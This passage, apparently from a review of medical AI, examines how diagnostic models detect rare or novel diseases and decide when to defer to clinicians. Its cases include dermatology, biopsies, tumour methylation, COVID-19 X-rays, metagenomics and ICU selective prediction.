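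The network had trained on four scans of each of the three diseases, so the reject bucket's 93.5% is a result for rare diseases, not novel ones. It shows that a few examples can help a great deal. The bucket did poorly on the photographs, so it had apparently learned what the three diseases look like rather than how to recognise unfamiliar images in general. Cosine distance on the exposed network did well in both tests, at 91.1% and 99.2%.

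No score works best in every test. Araújo and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which Mahalanobis distance worked best on everyday images but did worse than plain softmax confidence in one of the chest X-ray tests.

### Google's dermatology experiment

In 2021, Roy and colleagues tested near-OOD detection with far more diseases. They treated any condition with at least 100 of their 14,427 cases as common, which gave 26 common and 199 rare conditions. They used 68 of the rare conditions for training, 66 for validation, where they chose settings, and 65 for testing. No rare condition appeared in more than one set, so the network could not do well on the test by memorising what particular rare diseases look like. Cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, which the woman in Brussels had, was in the validation set.

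Roy and colleagues used a form of outlier exposure. They gave each of the 68 rare training conditions its own output, even those with only one or two cases, instead of using a single reject class that would have to cover everything from tattoos to pemphigus, a blistering autoimmune disease. This gave the network 94 outputs. They trained it with what they call a hierarchical outlier detection loss, which has two parts.

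The fine part is the usual cross-entropy loss, −log *p*(true condition). For the coarse part, they add up the probabilities of the 26 common conditions to get *p*(common) and those of the 68 rare ones to get *p*(rare). The coarse loss is −log *p*(common) for a patient with a common condition and −log *p*(rare) for a patient with a rare one. The total is

loss = fine loss + *λ* × coarse loss

where *λ* sets the weight of the coarse part. The best value they tried was 0.1.

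Suppose the network assigns a training case of pemphigus a probability of 10% for pemphigus, 30% for the other rare conditions and 60% for the common ones. The fine loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30 and the coarse loss is −log 0.4 = 0.92. With the coarse loss weighted by 0.1, the total is 2.39. If the network moves 20 percentage points from the common conditions to rare ones other than pemphigus, the fine loss stays the same, but the coarse loss falls to 0.51 and the total to 2.35. The coarse loss therefore rewards the network for classifying the case as rare, even when it picks the wrong rare condition.

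At test time, the novelty score is *p*(rare). For a patient with bullous pemphigoid, a related disease that was only in the test set, the classifier might assign no more than 5% to any single rare condition but 60% to all of them together. The system would ignore the individual conditions and use the 60% as a reason to defer.

| Method | AUROC | False positives at 95% true positives | Accuracy on common conditions |
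|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure, even spread | 72.9% | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One reject bucket | 75.6% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 68 rare outputs, *λ* = 0 | 78.3% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 68 rare outputs, *λ* = 0.1 | 79.4% | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| 68 rare outputs, *λ* = 0.5 | 75.1% | 76.3% | 62.6% |
| 68 rare outputs, *λ* = 1 | 71.3% | 80.7% | 50.5% |

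Most of the improvement over a single reject bucket came from giving the rare conditions separate outputs. Adding a coarse term with a small weight raised AUROC by about one point and cut the false-positive rate by seven points. Raising that weight to 1 pushed AUROC below that of plain softmax confidence and reduced accuracy on common conditions to about half. Roy and colleagues explain that a heavy coarse term nearly turns the task into sorting common from rare. Surprisingly, the network also got worse at that sorting, perhaps because it has to learn what individual diseases look like before it can recognise that a new one is different.

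The false-positive column is ambiguous because the paper does not state which group counts as positive, and researchers use both conventions. If rare cases are the positives, a threshold that catches 95% of them also flags 65.9% of the common cases. Out of 100 patients from the full teledermatology stream, the system would hand over 19 of the 20 with rare conditions and 53 of the 80 with common ones. If common cases are the positives, a threshold that accepts 95% of them also accepts 65.9% of the rare ones. The system would then answer 76 of the 80 common cases and wrongly answer 13 of the 20 rare ones. These are different thresholds, but the false-positive rate is probably close to 65.9% at both. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 79.4% would give a rate of about 69% under either convention. A clinic could not rely on the score alone in either case.

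The AUROC rose with the number of rare conditions in training, from 73.1% with 17 to 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with all 68. Roy and colleagues see no plateau, but the last two gains are small compared with the variation between training runs, so adding more conditions of the same kind might not help much.

They also combined five networks into an ensemble, chosen from 40 with different pre-training and losses because they worked best together on the validation set. The ensemble reached an AUROC of 83.0%, with 61.4% false positives and 76.3% accuracy on common conditions. It did best, at 89.2%, on rare conditions that can kill or permanently harm a patient if untreated, though the test set had only 64 such cases.

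Finally, they set penalties of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for abstaining unnecessarily on a common condition and 0 for abstaining on a rare one. The ensemble had a lower penalty than a simpler ensemble at every threshold they compared, and its penalty was lowest when it caught 92% of the rare cases.

That threshold would probably lead to too many deferrals in a real clinic, because 44% of the test cases had rare conditions, against about 20% in the full stream. With the test mix, the average penalty per patient is 0.28 for abstaining on everyone and 0.57 for answering everyone. With the clinic's mix, the penalties are 0.40 and 0.39, so there is much less reason to abstain. The matrix also has no penalty for referring a patient with a rare condition, even though referrals add to the workload of dermatologists who already have waiting lists.

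### Unusual biopsies of the stomach and colon

Dippel and colleagues applied outlier exposure to tissue slides and got stronger results. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, they collected 1,973 stomach and colon biopsies with common findings, such as normal tissue, chronic gastritis and benign polyps. They also collected 200 slides with unusual findings, 100 from each organ, including lymphomas, sarcomas and cancers that had spread from elsewhere. They used none of the unusual slides for training.

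The researchers used tissue from other organs in place of rare diseases. They cut each slide into small patches and trained one network for the stomach and another for the colon. Each network learned to tell common patches of its own organ from patches of 2,901 slides of other organs, including prostate, kidney, liver, lung and breast. A patch from an unusual stomach tumour should then look more like "something else" than like ordinary stomach. To score a whole biopsy, they averaged the scores of its highest-scoring 10% of patches, since a tumour may fill only a small part of the slide.

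How well the colon network detected unusual biopsies depended heavily on the outside examples. With everyday photographs, the network learned to tell tissue from photographs almost at once, but its AUROC for unusual biopsies was only 52%. The AUROC rose to 83% with cancer slides from a public archive and 91% with the hospital's own mixture of organs. The outside examples have to be similar enough to the familiar tissue that the network must learn the tissue's details.

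In the main test, the AUROC was 95.0% for the stomach and 91.0% for the colon. A nearest-neighbour score used features from a network that other researchers had pre-trained on tissue slides. It did almost as well, at 94.9% and 89.8%. Malignant tumours were the easiest group to detect in both organs.

The researchers then tested the networks, without retraining, on 349 slides from a Munich hospital that used a different scanner. The AUROC was 94.5% for the stomach and 85.9% for the colon. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on one laboratory, though they had removed slides with tears characteristic of the Munich laboratory and matched the severity of colon inflammation to the Berlin cases.

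The networks missed some diseases with subtle signs, including pseudomelanosis coli (a harmless brown discolouration of the colon) and intestinal spirochaetosis (an infection that appears as a thin fuzzy line of bacteria on the surface). Collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, two inflammatory diseases, were also difficult to detect. Pathologists often need special stains to diagnose the infection and the two forms of colitis, so part of the problem is missing evidence. An ideal system would flag such slides for staining, but a system that detects nothing unusual in a slide has no basis for flagging it.

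*Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* (Xi, 2026), a September 2026 summary for doctors, describes this same experiment and rates its evidence as good, but reports no new patients.

### The claim of risk-free automation

Dippel and colleagues also asked how many biopsies the software could clear without a pathologist. They set a threshold low enough that every unusual slide scored above it, then counted the cases below it. The table shows the share cleared at that threshold and at two looser ones.

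| Unusual slides caught | Stomach cases cleared | Colon cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% |

A few low-scoring slides lower the colon figure. When the researchers left out pseudomelanosis and spirochaetosis, which made up six of the 100 unusual colon slides, the share cleared with no misses rose from 4.2% to 22.3%. Leaving out pseudomelanosis, a harmless discolouration, is reasonable, but leaving out spirochaetosis, an infection, is harder to justify, and the network failed to detect either disease.

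The researchers conclude that software could already diagnose up to a third of biopsies with common findings "without the risk of missing any less frequent and potentially severe diseases". In LMU Munich's press release *AI in medicine*, Frederick Klauschen, one of the researchers, puts the share at a quarter to a third of cases.

The evidence does not support "without the risk". The researchers set the threshold using the same slides on which they counted the misses, so a count of zero was guaranteed. If the next unusual stomach biopsy resembles the 100 in the study, its score is equally likely to take any of 101 places in the ranking, so it has about a 1% chance of being the lowest and falling below the threshold.

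The true miss rate could be higher than the zero observed. If the software missed a share *m* of unusual biopsies, the chance of no misses in *n* slides would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For all 200 slides, that chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 1.5%, so the result cannot rule out a miss rate near 1.5%. However, the stomach and colon have separate networks and thresholds, and for the 100 slides of one organ the limit is about 3%.

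About 10% of biopsies have unusual findings. Out of 1,000 stomach biopsies, the software would clear more than 300, including, on average, one unusual case that no pathologist would see. That risk might be acceptable, since the researchers cite error rates of 0.1% to 10% for ordinary diagnosis, but a hospital would have to compare it with its own pathologists' errors on the same kind of slide.

These estimates assume that future unusual biopsies resemble the ones in the study. Of the 33 unusual stomach diagnoses, 17 appear on only one slide each. Since there are 100 slides, the Good–Turing estimate is a 17% chance that the next unusual stomach biopsy shows a disease outside the 33. The estimate is rough because the researchers took some of the slides from archives to widen the range of diseases. Still, the detector's miss rate is unknown for diseases that the study did not include, which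 are the ones it is most needed for.

A better test would set the threshold on the Berlin data and count the misses in Munich. The study reports AUROCs for Munich but not the number of misses. With only 28 unusual stomach slides from Munich, even zero misses would be consistent with a true miss rate of 10%.

### Tumour classifiers that can return "no match"

Doctors already use a tumour classifier that can decline to answer. DNA carries chemical marks called methylation, and their pattern differs between tumour types. A laboratory measures the marks at hundreds of thousands of sites, and the classifier compares their pattern with those of known tumours. The best-known classifier of this kind comes from Heidelberg and was originally built on about 2,800 brain and spinal tumours.

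According to *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*, an account of the DNA methylation classifier's use in Heidelberg, one version gave scores for 82 tumour classes and nine classes of non-tumour tissue. The 91 scores add up to one. The developers proposed accepting a class only if its score is at least 0.9. *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* reports that a threshold of 0.84 best balanced sensitivity and specificity, and that laboratories generally call a tumour with a score below 0.3 "no match".

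In *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, a study of 240 childhood tumours, 78% scored at least 0.84, 17% between 0.3 and 0.84, and 5% below 0.3. *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool* used a later version of the classifier and found that 82.8% of 163 childhood tumours scored at least 0.9. So roughly a fifth of children's tumours get no confident answer. A pathologist then relies on the microscope and other molecular tests, so "no match" is a real deferral. The confident answers are useful too. In studies cited by *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, adding the classifier changed the diagnosis in 9.8% to 25% of cases.

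Unmatched tumours can also lead researchers to new tumour types. A single strange profile might come from a poor sample, but unmatched tumours with similar profiles from several hospitals may share a type that nobody has described. Researchers can then check whether the patients also have similar mutations and outcomes. Once there are enough examples, the type can become a new class. The Heidelberg account describes more tumour types with each update, and *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* reports that adding many thousands of tumours has made the classifier better at recognising rare or previously ambiguous ones. Records of the cases a system could not answer are therefore valuable even when nobody can diagnose them at the time.

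A new tumour type that resembles a known class could still score above the 0.9 threshold. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) collected 33 tumours that were outside the training data and that a classifier in clinical use had misclassified. A neural network gave 14 of them a score above 0.9. This shows that the threshold can fail on real patients, but 14 in 33 is not an estimate of how often it misses unfamiliar tumours, because the researchers chose cases that had already been misclassified.

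Their study adds a separate novelty score. For each known tumour type, the software finds the direction in the network's features along which that type's training samples best line up. A new sample scores high if it points away from all of these directions, similar to cosine distance in the eye study. The researchers trained one network on 65 classes of sarcoma, a group of bone and soft-tissue tumours, and tested it with brain tumours as the unfamiliar cases, then swapped the two groups. The AUROC was 97.6% in the first test and 95.7% in the second, and a nearest-neighbour score came within one point both times.

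Telling brain tumours from sarcomas is easier than spotting a new type of sarcoma, so the test is closer to far OOD than near OOD. The two collections also came from different versions of the measuring device, which could make samples look unfamiliar for technical reasons. Six tumour types occur in both collections, which gave the researchers a partial check on this. Brain-collection samples of these types mostly got low novelty scores, as they should, but their scores were higher on average than those of the sarcoma training samples. Technical differences may therefore explain a small part of the result.

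The 33 clinical errors are more relevant. Their median novelty score was about 0.82, compared with 0.31 for the sarcoma training samples, and the average AUROC was 97.6%. The familiar and unfamiliar samples again came from different sources. A stronger test would include ordinary, correctly classified tumours from the same clinic and measure how often the score wrongly flags them.

False alarms matter because unfamiliar tumours are uncommon. In the sarcoma test, the false-positive rate was 6.9% at a true-positive rate of 95%. If 10 in 1,000 tumours were of an unknown type, the score would flag nine or ten of them along with 50 to 70 familiar ones, depending on whether familiar or unfamiliar tumours count as positive. About one flag in seven would be correct. Alom and colleagues suggest sending flagged cases to a specialist pathologist, a different molecular test or a meeting of tumour experts.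 A laboratory might accept six unnecessary reviews to prevent one wrong cancer diagnosis, but it would need the staff to do them.

### Who chooses the unfamiliar diseases

In all these experiments, the researchers decide which diseases count as unfamiliar, and that choice can change the result as much as the method does. Recent benchmarks choose differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) withholds the less common classes of a data set, or separates healthy from diseased when there are only two classes. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats some diagnoses in each collection as familiar and others as unfamiliar. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods that train only on normal images.

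A detector trained only on healthy skin would flag any abnormality, including ordinary eczema, so it could not single out the patient whose apparent eczema is a lymphoma. To decide when to defer, a system needs training on common diseases as well as normal tissue, as in the dermatology and biopsy studies.

Some benchmarks also mix new diseases with easier or unrelated problems. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) assembles 21 test sets in five groups. One group contains diseases absent from training, while another simulates faults such as blurring from head movement. A method could average well over the 21 sets and still miss most new diseases. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) separates unseen medical conditions from unrelated inputs such as pictures of cats, which makes that failure easier to see.

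Some of the withheld diseases may also have appeared in the training data. Two of the five networks in the Google ensemble had pre-trained on a large set of unlabelled skin images, mostly from skin cancer clinics. Those images could easily have included some of the withheld conditions, in which case the researchers withheld only the labels. In the biopsy study, the slides from other organs included diseased tissue, so the stomach network may have trained on breast cancer before it was tested on breast cancer that had spread to the stomach. Neither study shows how much this helped, but both results could be somewhat too optimistic for a disease that appears in no hospital's archive.

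Information about the test diseases can also leak through a detector's settings. Tuning a detector on the same diseases later used to test it will inflate its results. Roy and colleagues avoided this by tuning on 66 rare conditions and testing on 65 others. Cui and colleagues point to a harder version of the problem, deciding when to stop training without any abnormal examples to check against.

Experimenters can withhold only a disease they already know, because they need its name to remove its cases from the training data and to mark the network's answers. Cases of a disease unknown to medicine would stay in the data under another name, as cases of VEXAS syndrome could have before 2020, and the network would learn them as familiar.

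Methylation archives would allow a stricter test. Laboratories could run an old version of the classifier on stored tumours whose types researchers described only later, then count how many it labelled "no match" and how many it confidently assigned to the wrong class. Nobody could have chosen those types to make the test easy or hard.

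## Tests with new infectious diseases

COVID-19 came close to providing such a test, because nobody could have chosen it in advance. It also showed why an emerging infection is harder to recognise than a rare disease. A doctor who suspects mycosis fungoides can order a biopsy, and the pathologist knows what to look for. The first COVID-19 patients had a disease with no name and no test, so no one could have labelled their X-rays correctly. Their fever, cough and pneumonia were much like those caused by other viruses, so a single patient would hardly stand out on a winter ward. Doctors in Wuhan became suspicious in December 2019 because they saw several such patients within a short time, many with links to the same seafood market.

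A mistake also harms people other than the patient. If onward infections raise the penalty for an error from 10 to 100 while the penalty for deferring stays at 2, Chow's rule raises the confidence threshold for answering from 80% to 98%.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

*Viral Pneumonia Screening on Chest X-ray Images Using Confidence-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, March 2020) describes a detector built without any COVID-19 images. The data came from 5,977 cases of viral pneumonia and 37,393 people who were healthy or had another kind of pneumonia. The network gives each X-ray an anomaly score, which it is trained to raise for viral pneumonia, and a confidence score, which estimates how reliable the anomaly score is. It flags the X-ray if the anomaly score is high or the confidence score is low.

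The researchers then tested the detector on 106 COVID-19 cases and 107 normal controls. Its AUROC was 83.6%. It correctly flagged 76 of the 106 cases (71.7% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 28 of the 107 controls (73.8% specificity).

The network detected viral pneumonia in general rather than a new disease. It had learned to flag the older viral pneumonias too, and the test did not measure whether it could tell COVID-19 apart from them. A doctor who saw the flag in December 2019 might reasonably have thought of influenza. The flag could still have helped doctors choose whom to test further, but if 10 of 10,000 patients had the new disease and the rest resembled the controls, the network would flag about seven of the 10 and 2,600 of the others.

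*Anomaly Detection Approach to Identify Early Cases in a Pandemic* (Khan, Khoshbakhtian and Ashraf, 2020) compared COVID-19 with other pneumonias. It used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code (here 128 numbers) and then rebuilds the image from that code. The network is trained only on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of the error serves as the novelty score. The dataset had 8,851 X-rays of healthy people, 6,052 of other pneumonias and 498 of COVID-19.

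| Images treated as familiar | AUROC for COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| Healthy people | 76.5% |
| Healthy people and other pneumonias | 69.0% |
| Other pneumonias only | 67.8% |

The last row resembles what a hospital faces at the start of an outbreak, since the hospital already knows that the patient has pneumonia. In that comparison, the detector gives the COVID-19 image a lower novelty score than the other pneumonia image about one time in three. Khan and colleagues suggest that this happens because the two kinds of pneumonia look alike on an X-ray.

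Chest X-rays of infected people sometimes show no disease. *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs* reports on 3,231 people, of whom 168 tested positive for the virus. A chest radiologist reviewed a sample that included all the positives, and scored 65% of the readable images from infected people as normal, compared with 60% of those from uninfected people. At best, the radiologist identified 30% of the infected people while wrongly flagging 27% of the uninfected. An AI system built to find COVID-19 reached an AUROC of 0.60 on the same images. Handing these cases from the software to the radiologist would have helped very little, because neither could reliably detect infection without a laboratory test.

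### Three coronaviruses, three thresholds

In *Deep-Precognitive Diagnosis* (2022), Chharia, Upadhyay and colleagues trained a model on normal X-rays and X-rays of bacterial pneumonia, then tested it on COVID-19, SARS and MERS, three coronavirus diseases absent from its training data. They say such a model could detect new diseases early in their spread and give "an early warning of a future pandemic".

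The model is open-class, so it can add a disease to its list. A standard image network first turns each X-ray into 512 numbers, which the model treats as a point in space. During training, the model draws boxes around the points of each known class. A new image inside a box gets a membership score of 1 for that class, and the score falls with distance from the box. If the highest score is below a threshold, the model labels the image novel. Once it has collected enough novel images, it creates a new class for them and assigns later cases to it without full retraining.

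The researchers chose thresholds of 0.45 for MERS, 0.50 for SARS and 0.70 for COVID-19, each time by looking at how the model scored the supposedly unknown disease. A COVID-19 image with a membership of 0.6 counts as novel under the COVID-19 threshold but as familiar under the other two. A hospital, however, would have to pick one threshold before an unknown disease appeared, and the experiment doesn't show how accurate the model would be with a threshold chosen that way.

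The choice of familiar diseases also makes the task easier. If the list has only "normal" and "bacterial pneumonia", influenza pneumonia and tuberculosis would also count as novel. The new class could therefore include several existing diseases before a new one appeared.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in X-rays the way many teams did early in the pandemic, with positive images from a public collection assembled from journal figures and websites and negative images from a single American hospital. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. They had partly learned which collection an image came from. Swapping the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body between a positive and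 a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19.

A novelty detector is at least as vulnerable to this problem, because any difference from its training images can raise the score. Chharia and colleagues took their coronavirus images from the same public collection, and their other images are X-rays of children aged one to five. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), a review of COVID-19 imaging models, warns that a model given adult COVID-19 patients and very young pneumonia patients may merely separate adults from children. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found a similar weakness in the data set that Khan and colleagues used, where sharpness and contrast alone help to distinguish positive images from negative ones.

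The three-coronavirus test therefore shows that the model can separate some groups of images from its training set when a threshold is fitted to each group. It does not establish that the model separated them because of the disease. A fairer test would use X-rays taken at one hospital before and after the virus arrived, include patients with influenza, and set the threshold using only the earlier images.

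### Sequencing a sample that matches nothing

Genetic tests avoid much of this ambiguity, but the usual kind, PCR, copies only a stretch of genetic material that its designers chose in advance. A new virus can therefore produce the same negative result as no virus. Chharia and colleagues note that PCR can miss a newly evolved coronavirus until someone has sequenced it.

Metagenomic sequencing instead reads whatever genetic material is in the sample, usually as millions of short fragments called reads. A common type of classifier cuts each read into overlapping stretches of, say, 31 letters and looks them up in a table built from known genomes. If a stretch occurs in several related species, the software can assign the read to the family they share. If too little matches, it abstains and leaves the read unclassified.

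How much of a new virus stays unclassified depends on its relatives. Suppose it differs from the closest known virus at 20% of positions, roughly the gap between the viruses behind COVID-19 and SARS. If the differences fall at random, a 31-letter stretch survives intact with probability

0.8³¹ ≈ 0.001,

and only about one 150-letter read in forty contains such a stretch. Real viruses preserve some regions better than others, so the true share would be higher. The laboratory would still see a few reads that point to a coronavirus and many that match nothing.

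A few sequencing reads can produce a wrong name. A laboratory report that circulated among Wuhan doctors on 30 December 2019 identified the virus as "SARS coronavirus". That was wrong, but it was far more useful than a negative result because it gave doctors reason to expect a dangerous infection that could spread between people.

An unclassified read is weak evidence by itself, because most samples contain some from sequencing errors, contamination or harmless uncatalogued microbes. To follow them up, a laboratory first joins overlapping reads into longer sequences. It can then translate these into protein sequences and search for distant relatives, since proteins usually change more slowly than the genes that encode them. It also checks blank control samples, where a contaminant from the reagents would appear too. If a plausible new virus remains, the laboratory can design a PCR test for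 it and look for it in other patients with the same illness, because the virus may be harmless and only happen to be present in the first patient.

A laboratory that reports only matches to a fixed panel of known pathogens may send the doctor a negative result without anyone examining the unclassified sequencing reads. An "unclassified" result works as a deferral only if someone has the job of examining those reads and the authority to ask for more samples.

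### Counting patients

A detector that is poor at classifying individual patients can still reveal an outbreak if the outbreak raises the total number of flags noticeably. Suppose a hospital network runs the detector of Zhang and colleagues on 1,000 X-rays a week, with the error rate measured on their controls. The network would get about 262 flags in an ordinary week, give or take 14 by chance. Ten additional patients with a new viral pneumonia would add about seven flags, too few to notice. A hundred additional patients would add about 72 flags, which would be hard to miss. By then, however, the outbreak would be large, and a normal influenza season would produce the same rise.

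It would be better to pool hospitals' counts of pneumonia cases that remain unexplained after the standard tests, because a rise can be too small for any one hospital, doctor or diagnostic model to distinguish from chance in its own patients. Suppose that five hospitals each have four such cases in an average week, and one week each has eight. If cases arrive independently, a single hospital would see eight or more by chance about once in 20 weeks, so none of the five has much reason to worry. Together they have 40 cases instead of the expected 20, and a total that high would occur by chance in only about one week in 19,000.

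These figures apply only if the background rate of cases is steady. Winter, a new testing policy or a change in how doctors record pneumonia would all cause false alarms, so a working system has to compare each week with similar weeks in earlier years. The system also has to receive the cases, and if a diagnostic model labels each of the 40 patients "probable viral pneumonia", they drop out of the count of unexplained illness, even if the label is a sensible guess for each patient individually.

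### Language models and outbreaks after their training

A language model's training text stops at a date called its training cutoff. One test would be to give the model cases of a disease first described after that date, with and without web search. No such test appears to have been published, and the closest studies use new documents about medicine in general.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers depend on the latest clinical guidelines. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. The paper suggests that this is because recent knowledge appears less often in training text. If the same holds for diseases, one described a few months before the cutoff may be nearly as unfamiliar to the model as one described after it. A rule that made the model cautious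 only about events after its cutoff would miss diseases described shortly before it.

*EpiQAL* (2026) tested 14 models on questions built from 96 articles that *PLOS Neglected Tropical Diseases* published in March 2026, after all but one of the models had been released. The models ranked in almost the same order as on older articles. Accuracy could have fallen across all the models without changing their ranking, but the scores of one model, Mistral Large, also changed little, from 90% to 88%, 64% to 59% and 69% to 72% on the three parts of the test. These results are reassuring about questions drawn from new papers, but they are little evidence of whether a model could recognise a disease before anyone has written a paper about it.

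Researchers could run the missing test with a model trained only on text from before December 2019. They would give it notes from the first Wuhan patients, mixed with notes from influenza patients, and limit its search tool to pages that existed on a chosen day. A search on 20 December would have found nothing about the disease. By 1 January it would have found news of an unexplained cluster of pneumonia, and by 12 January the virus's genome. Search can help with the thousandth patient, and perhaps with the first patient in another city, but it can't identify the disease in the very first patient because nothing has been published about it. In that case, the model should recognise that the illness remains unexplained, ask about travel and sick contacts, and report it.

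### Who should receive the case

The people an AI could defer to may not know the answer either. In *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024) described invented patients, each with one of 50 known diseases, and asked language models to identify the disease. They asked the same of seven doctors and public-health researchers with experience in the field, who could not look anything up. Gemini Ultra, a Google model that newer ones have long since overtaken, named the right disease 61.5% of the time. On the short-answer questions, it scored significantly higher than the average of the five best experts, and higher than their majority answer.

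Yet the five experts as a group scored significantly higher than Gemini when a question counted as correct if at least one of them got it right. Together they had the knowledge, but it was spread across people with different specialities. In practice, someone would have to work out which expert to believe, and perhaps none of them would be right about a new pathogen.

In the same study, Gemini did worse when the researchers changed a patient's location from a place where the disease occurs to San Francisco, especially if the description left out other details. Location is normally a good clue, but emerging infections appear in unexpected places, where it can point away from the correct diagnosis.

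Under the formal rules for deferral, the value of a hand-over depends on how likely the recipient is to diagnose this patient correctly. A public-health office rates poorly by that measure because it may not know what the patient has. But it can compare the case with reports from other hospitals, which mostly helps people who have not yet fallen ill.

A possible new infection therefore needs to be reported to both the bedside clinician and the health authority. The clinician can isolate the patient, begin treatment and take samples while they are still informative. The health authority needs a short report with the date, place, main symptoms and negative test results so that it can count similar cases and arrange sequencing. Its staff could not investigate every unusual X-ray, so most reports should only add to the count. Some cases deserve a phone call the same day, such as a nurse who develops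 unexplained pneumonia after caring for a patient who also had it.

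## Deferral methods tried on patient data

Tests on hospital data show that the usual methods for deciding when to defer can fail on less frequent diseases, even when they work on common ones. These diseases have some labeled examples in the training data, so deciding when to defer should be easier for them than for diseases that are missing altogether.

### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

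*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested selective prediction on data from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Each case combined a chest X-ray with recorded measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. The models had to judge which of 25 conditions the patient had, and a patient could have several.

The 7,841 training cases included all 25 conditions, none of which was rare in the legal sense. The most frequent, fluid and electrolyte disorders, appeared in 45% of cases. The least frequent, a mixed group called "other upper respiratory disease", appeared in 6.3%, or 500 cases.

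The researchers compared one model that used only the measurements, one that used only the X-ray, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) that combined the two. Each model gives the probability that the patient has each condition. The uncertainty score is the entropy of that probability, which is highest when the probability is 50% and falls as it approaches 0% or 100%. The system therefore hands over the cases nearest 50% first.

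To test whether deferral helps, the researchers computed the AUROC for the cases that remained at each deferral threshold and summarised the curve as a "selective AUROC". This should be higher than the ordinary AUROC if the system defers the right cases, but on average it was lower for all five models. MedFuse, the most accurate model, had a selective AUROC of 0.705 and an ordinary AUROC of 0.739.

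| Condition | Share of cases | AUROC, all cases | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other upper respiratory disease | 6.3% | 0.649 | 0.532 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease (mainly stroke) | 8.0% | 0.856 | 0.560 |
| Conduction disorders | 10.8% | 0.824 | 0.826 |
| Diabetes with complications | 11.8% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
| Pneumonia | 18.8% | 0.750 | 0.669 |
| Respiratory failure | 28.4% | 0.817 | 0.872 |
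| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45.5% | 0.718 | 0.755 |

With MedFuse, deferral raised the AUROC for all nine conditions found in more than 23% of cases and lowered it for 15 of the 16 less frequent ones. The exception was conduction disorders (faults in the heart's electrical system), which the X-ray model recognised well, probably because many of the patients have pacemakers.

The selective AUROC probably overstates the harm for a hospital that defers only a few cases. It covers every threshold, including those at which the system defers nearly every patient and hardly any with the condition remain. The AUROC often collapsed at those extremes. DrFuse and MeTra showed moderate gains at intermediate thresholds.

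### How a system can keep the wrong cases

Lechuga López and colleagues blame overconfidence about patients who have the condition, the minority class. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. MedFuse's error was about 2 percentage points over all patients, but 49 points for patients who had the condition and 9 for those who did not.

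A system can hand over easy cases and keep hard ones. In an invented example, 80 of 1,000 patients have had a stroke, and the model sorts the patients into two groups.

| Group | Patients | Strokes | Model's answer | Confidence | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical signs | 50 | 45 | Stroke | 60% | 90% |
| No typical signs | 950 | 35 | No stroke | 97% | 96.3% |

If the model answers every case, it misses 35 strokes and raises five false alarms. Suppose doctors have time to review 50 patients. The system refers the first group to them because its confidence is lower for those patients. That group includes the 45 strokes the model had already identified correctly, so doctors do not review the 35 it missed.

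The error rate among answered cases falls slightly, from 4.0% to 3.7%, so a risk-coverage curve would show an improvement. But the AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.50 because all the remaining patients have the same score. The model is wrong about every stroke patient it does not defer. The overall calibration error in this example is about 2 points, similar to MedFuse's.

Better calibration alone would not solve the problem. With accurate confidences of 90% for the first group and 96.3% for the second, the model would still hand over the first group. Consistent with this, temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all of a model's scores by the same factor, left MedFuse's average selective AUROC at 0.705 in the intensive-care study.

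Unequal losses would change the order. If a missed stroke has a loss of 50 and a false alarm a loss of 10, the expected loss per patient is 1.0 in the first group and about 1.8 in the second, so the second group should have priority for review. The system would still have no way to choose among that group's 950 patients, and 50 picked at random would include only about two strokes. A better choice requires information that separates the hidden strokes from the healthy patients.

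The minority-class calibration errors also need careful interpretation, because they are high for almost any infrequent condition that is hard to recognise. A model that gives every patient a 6% chance of a condition that 6% of them have is perfectly calibrated overall, but its error among patients with the condition is 94 points. MedFuse's error for the least frequent condition was 92. In all three combined models, conditions with a higher minority-class error also had worse selective results. That may be partly because models do badly on infrequent conditions by both measures, and not because one causes the other.

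### Giving infrequent conditions more weight

A common remedy is to weight errors on uncommon conditions more heavily during training. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and each of them is counted nine times. The network then learns as if half of all patients had the condition, and a patient with a true chance of 10% gets a probability of 50%. Uncertainty is now greatest for patients with an average chance of the condition, so the system no longer defers its best-recognised cases first.

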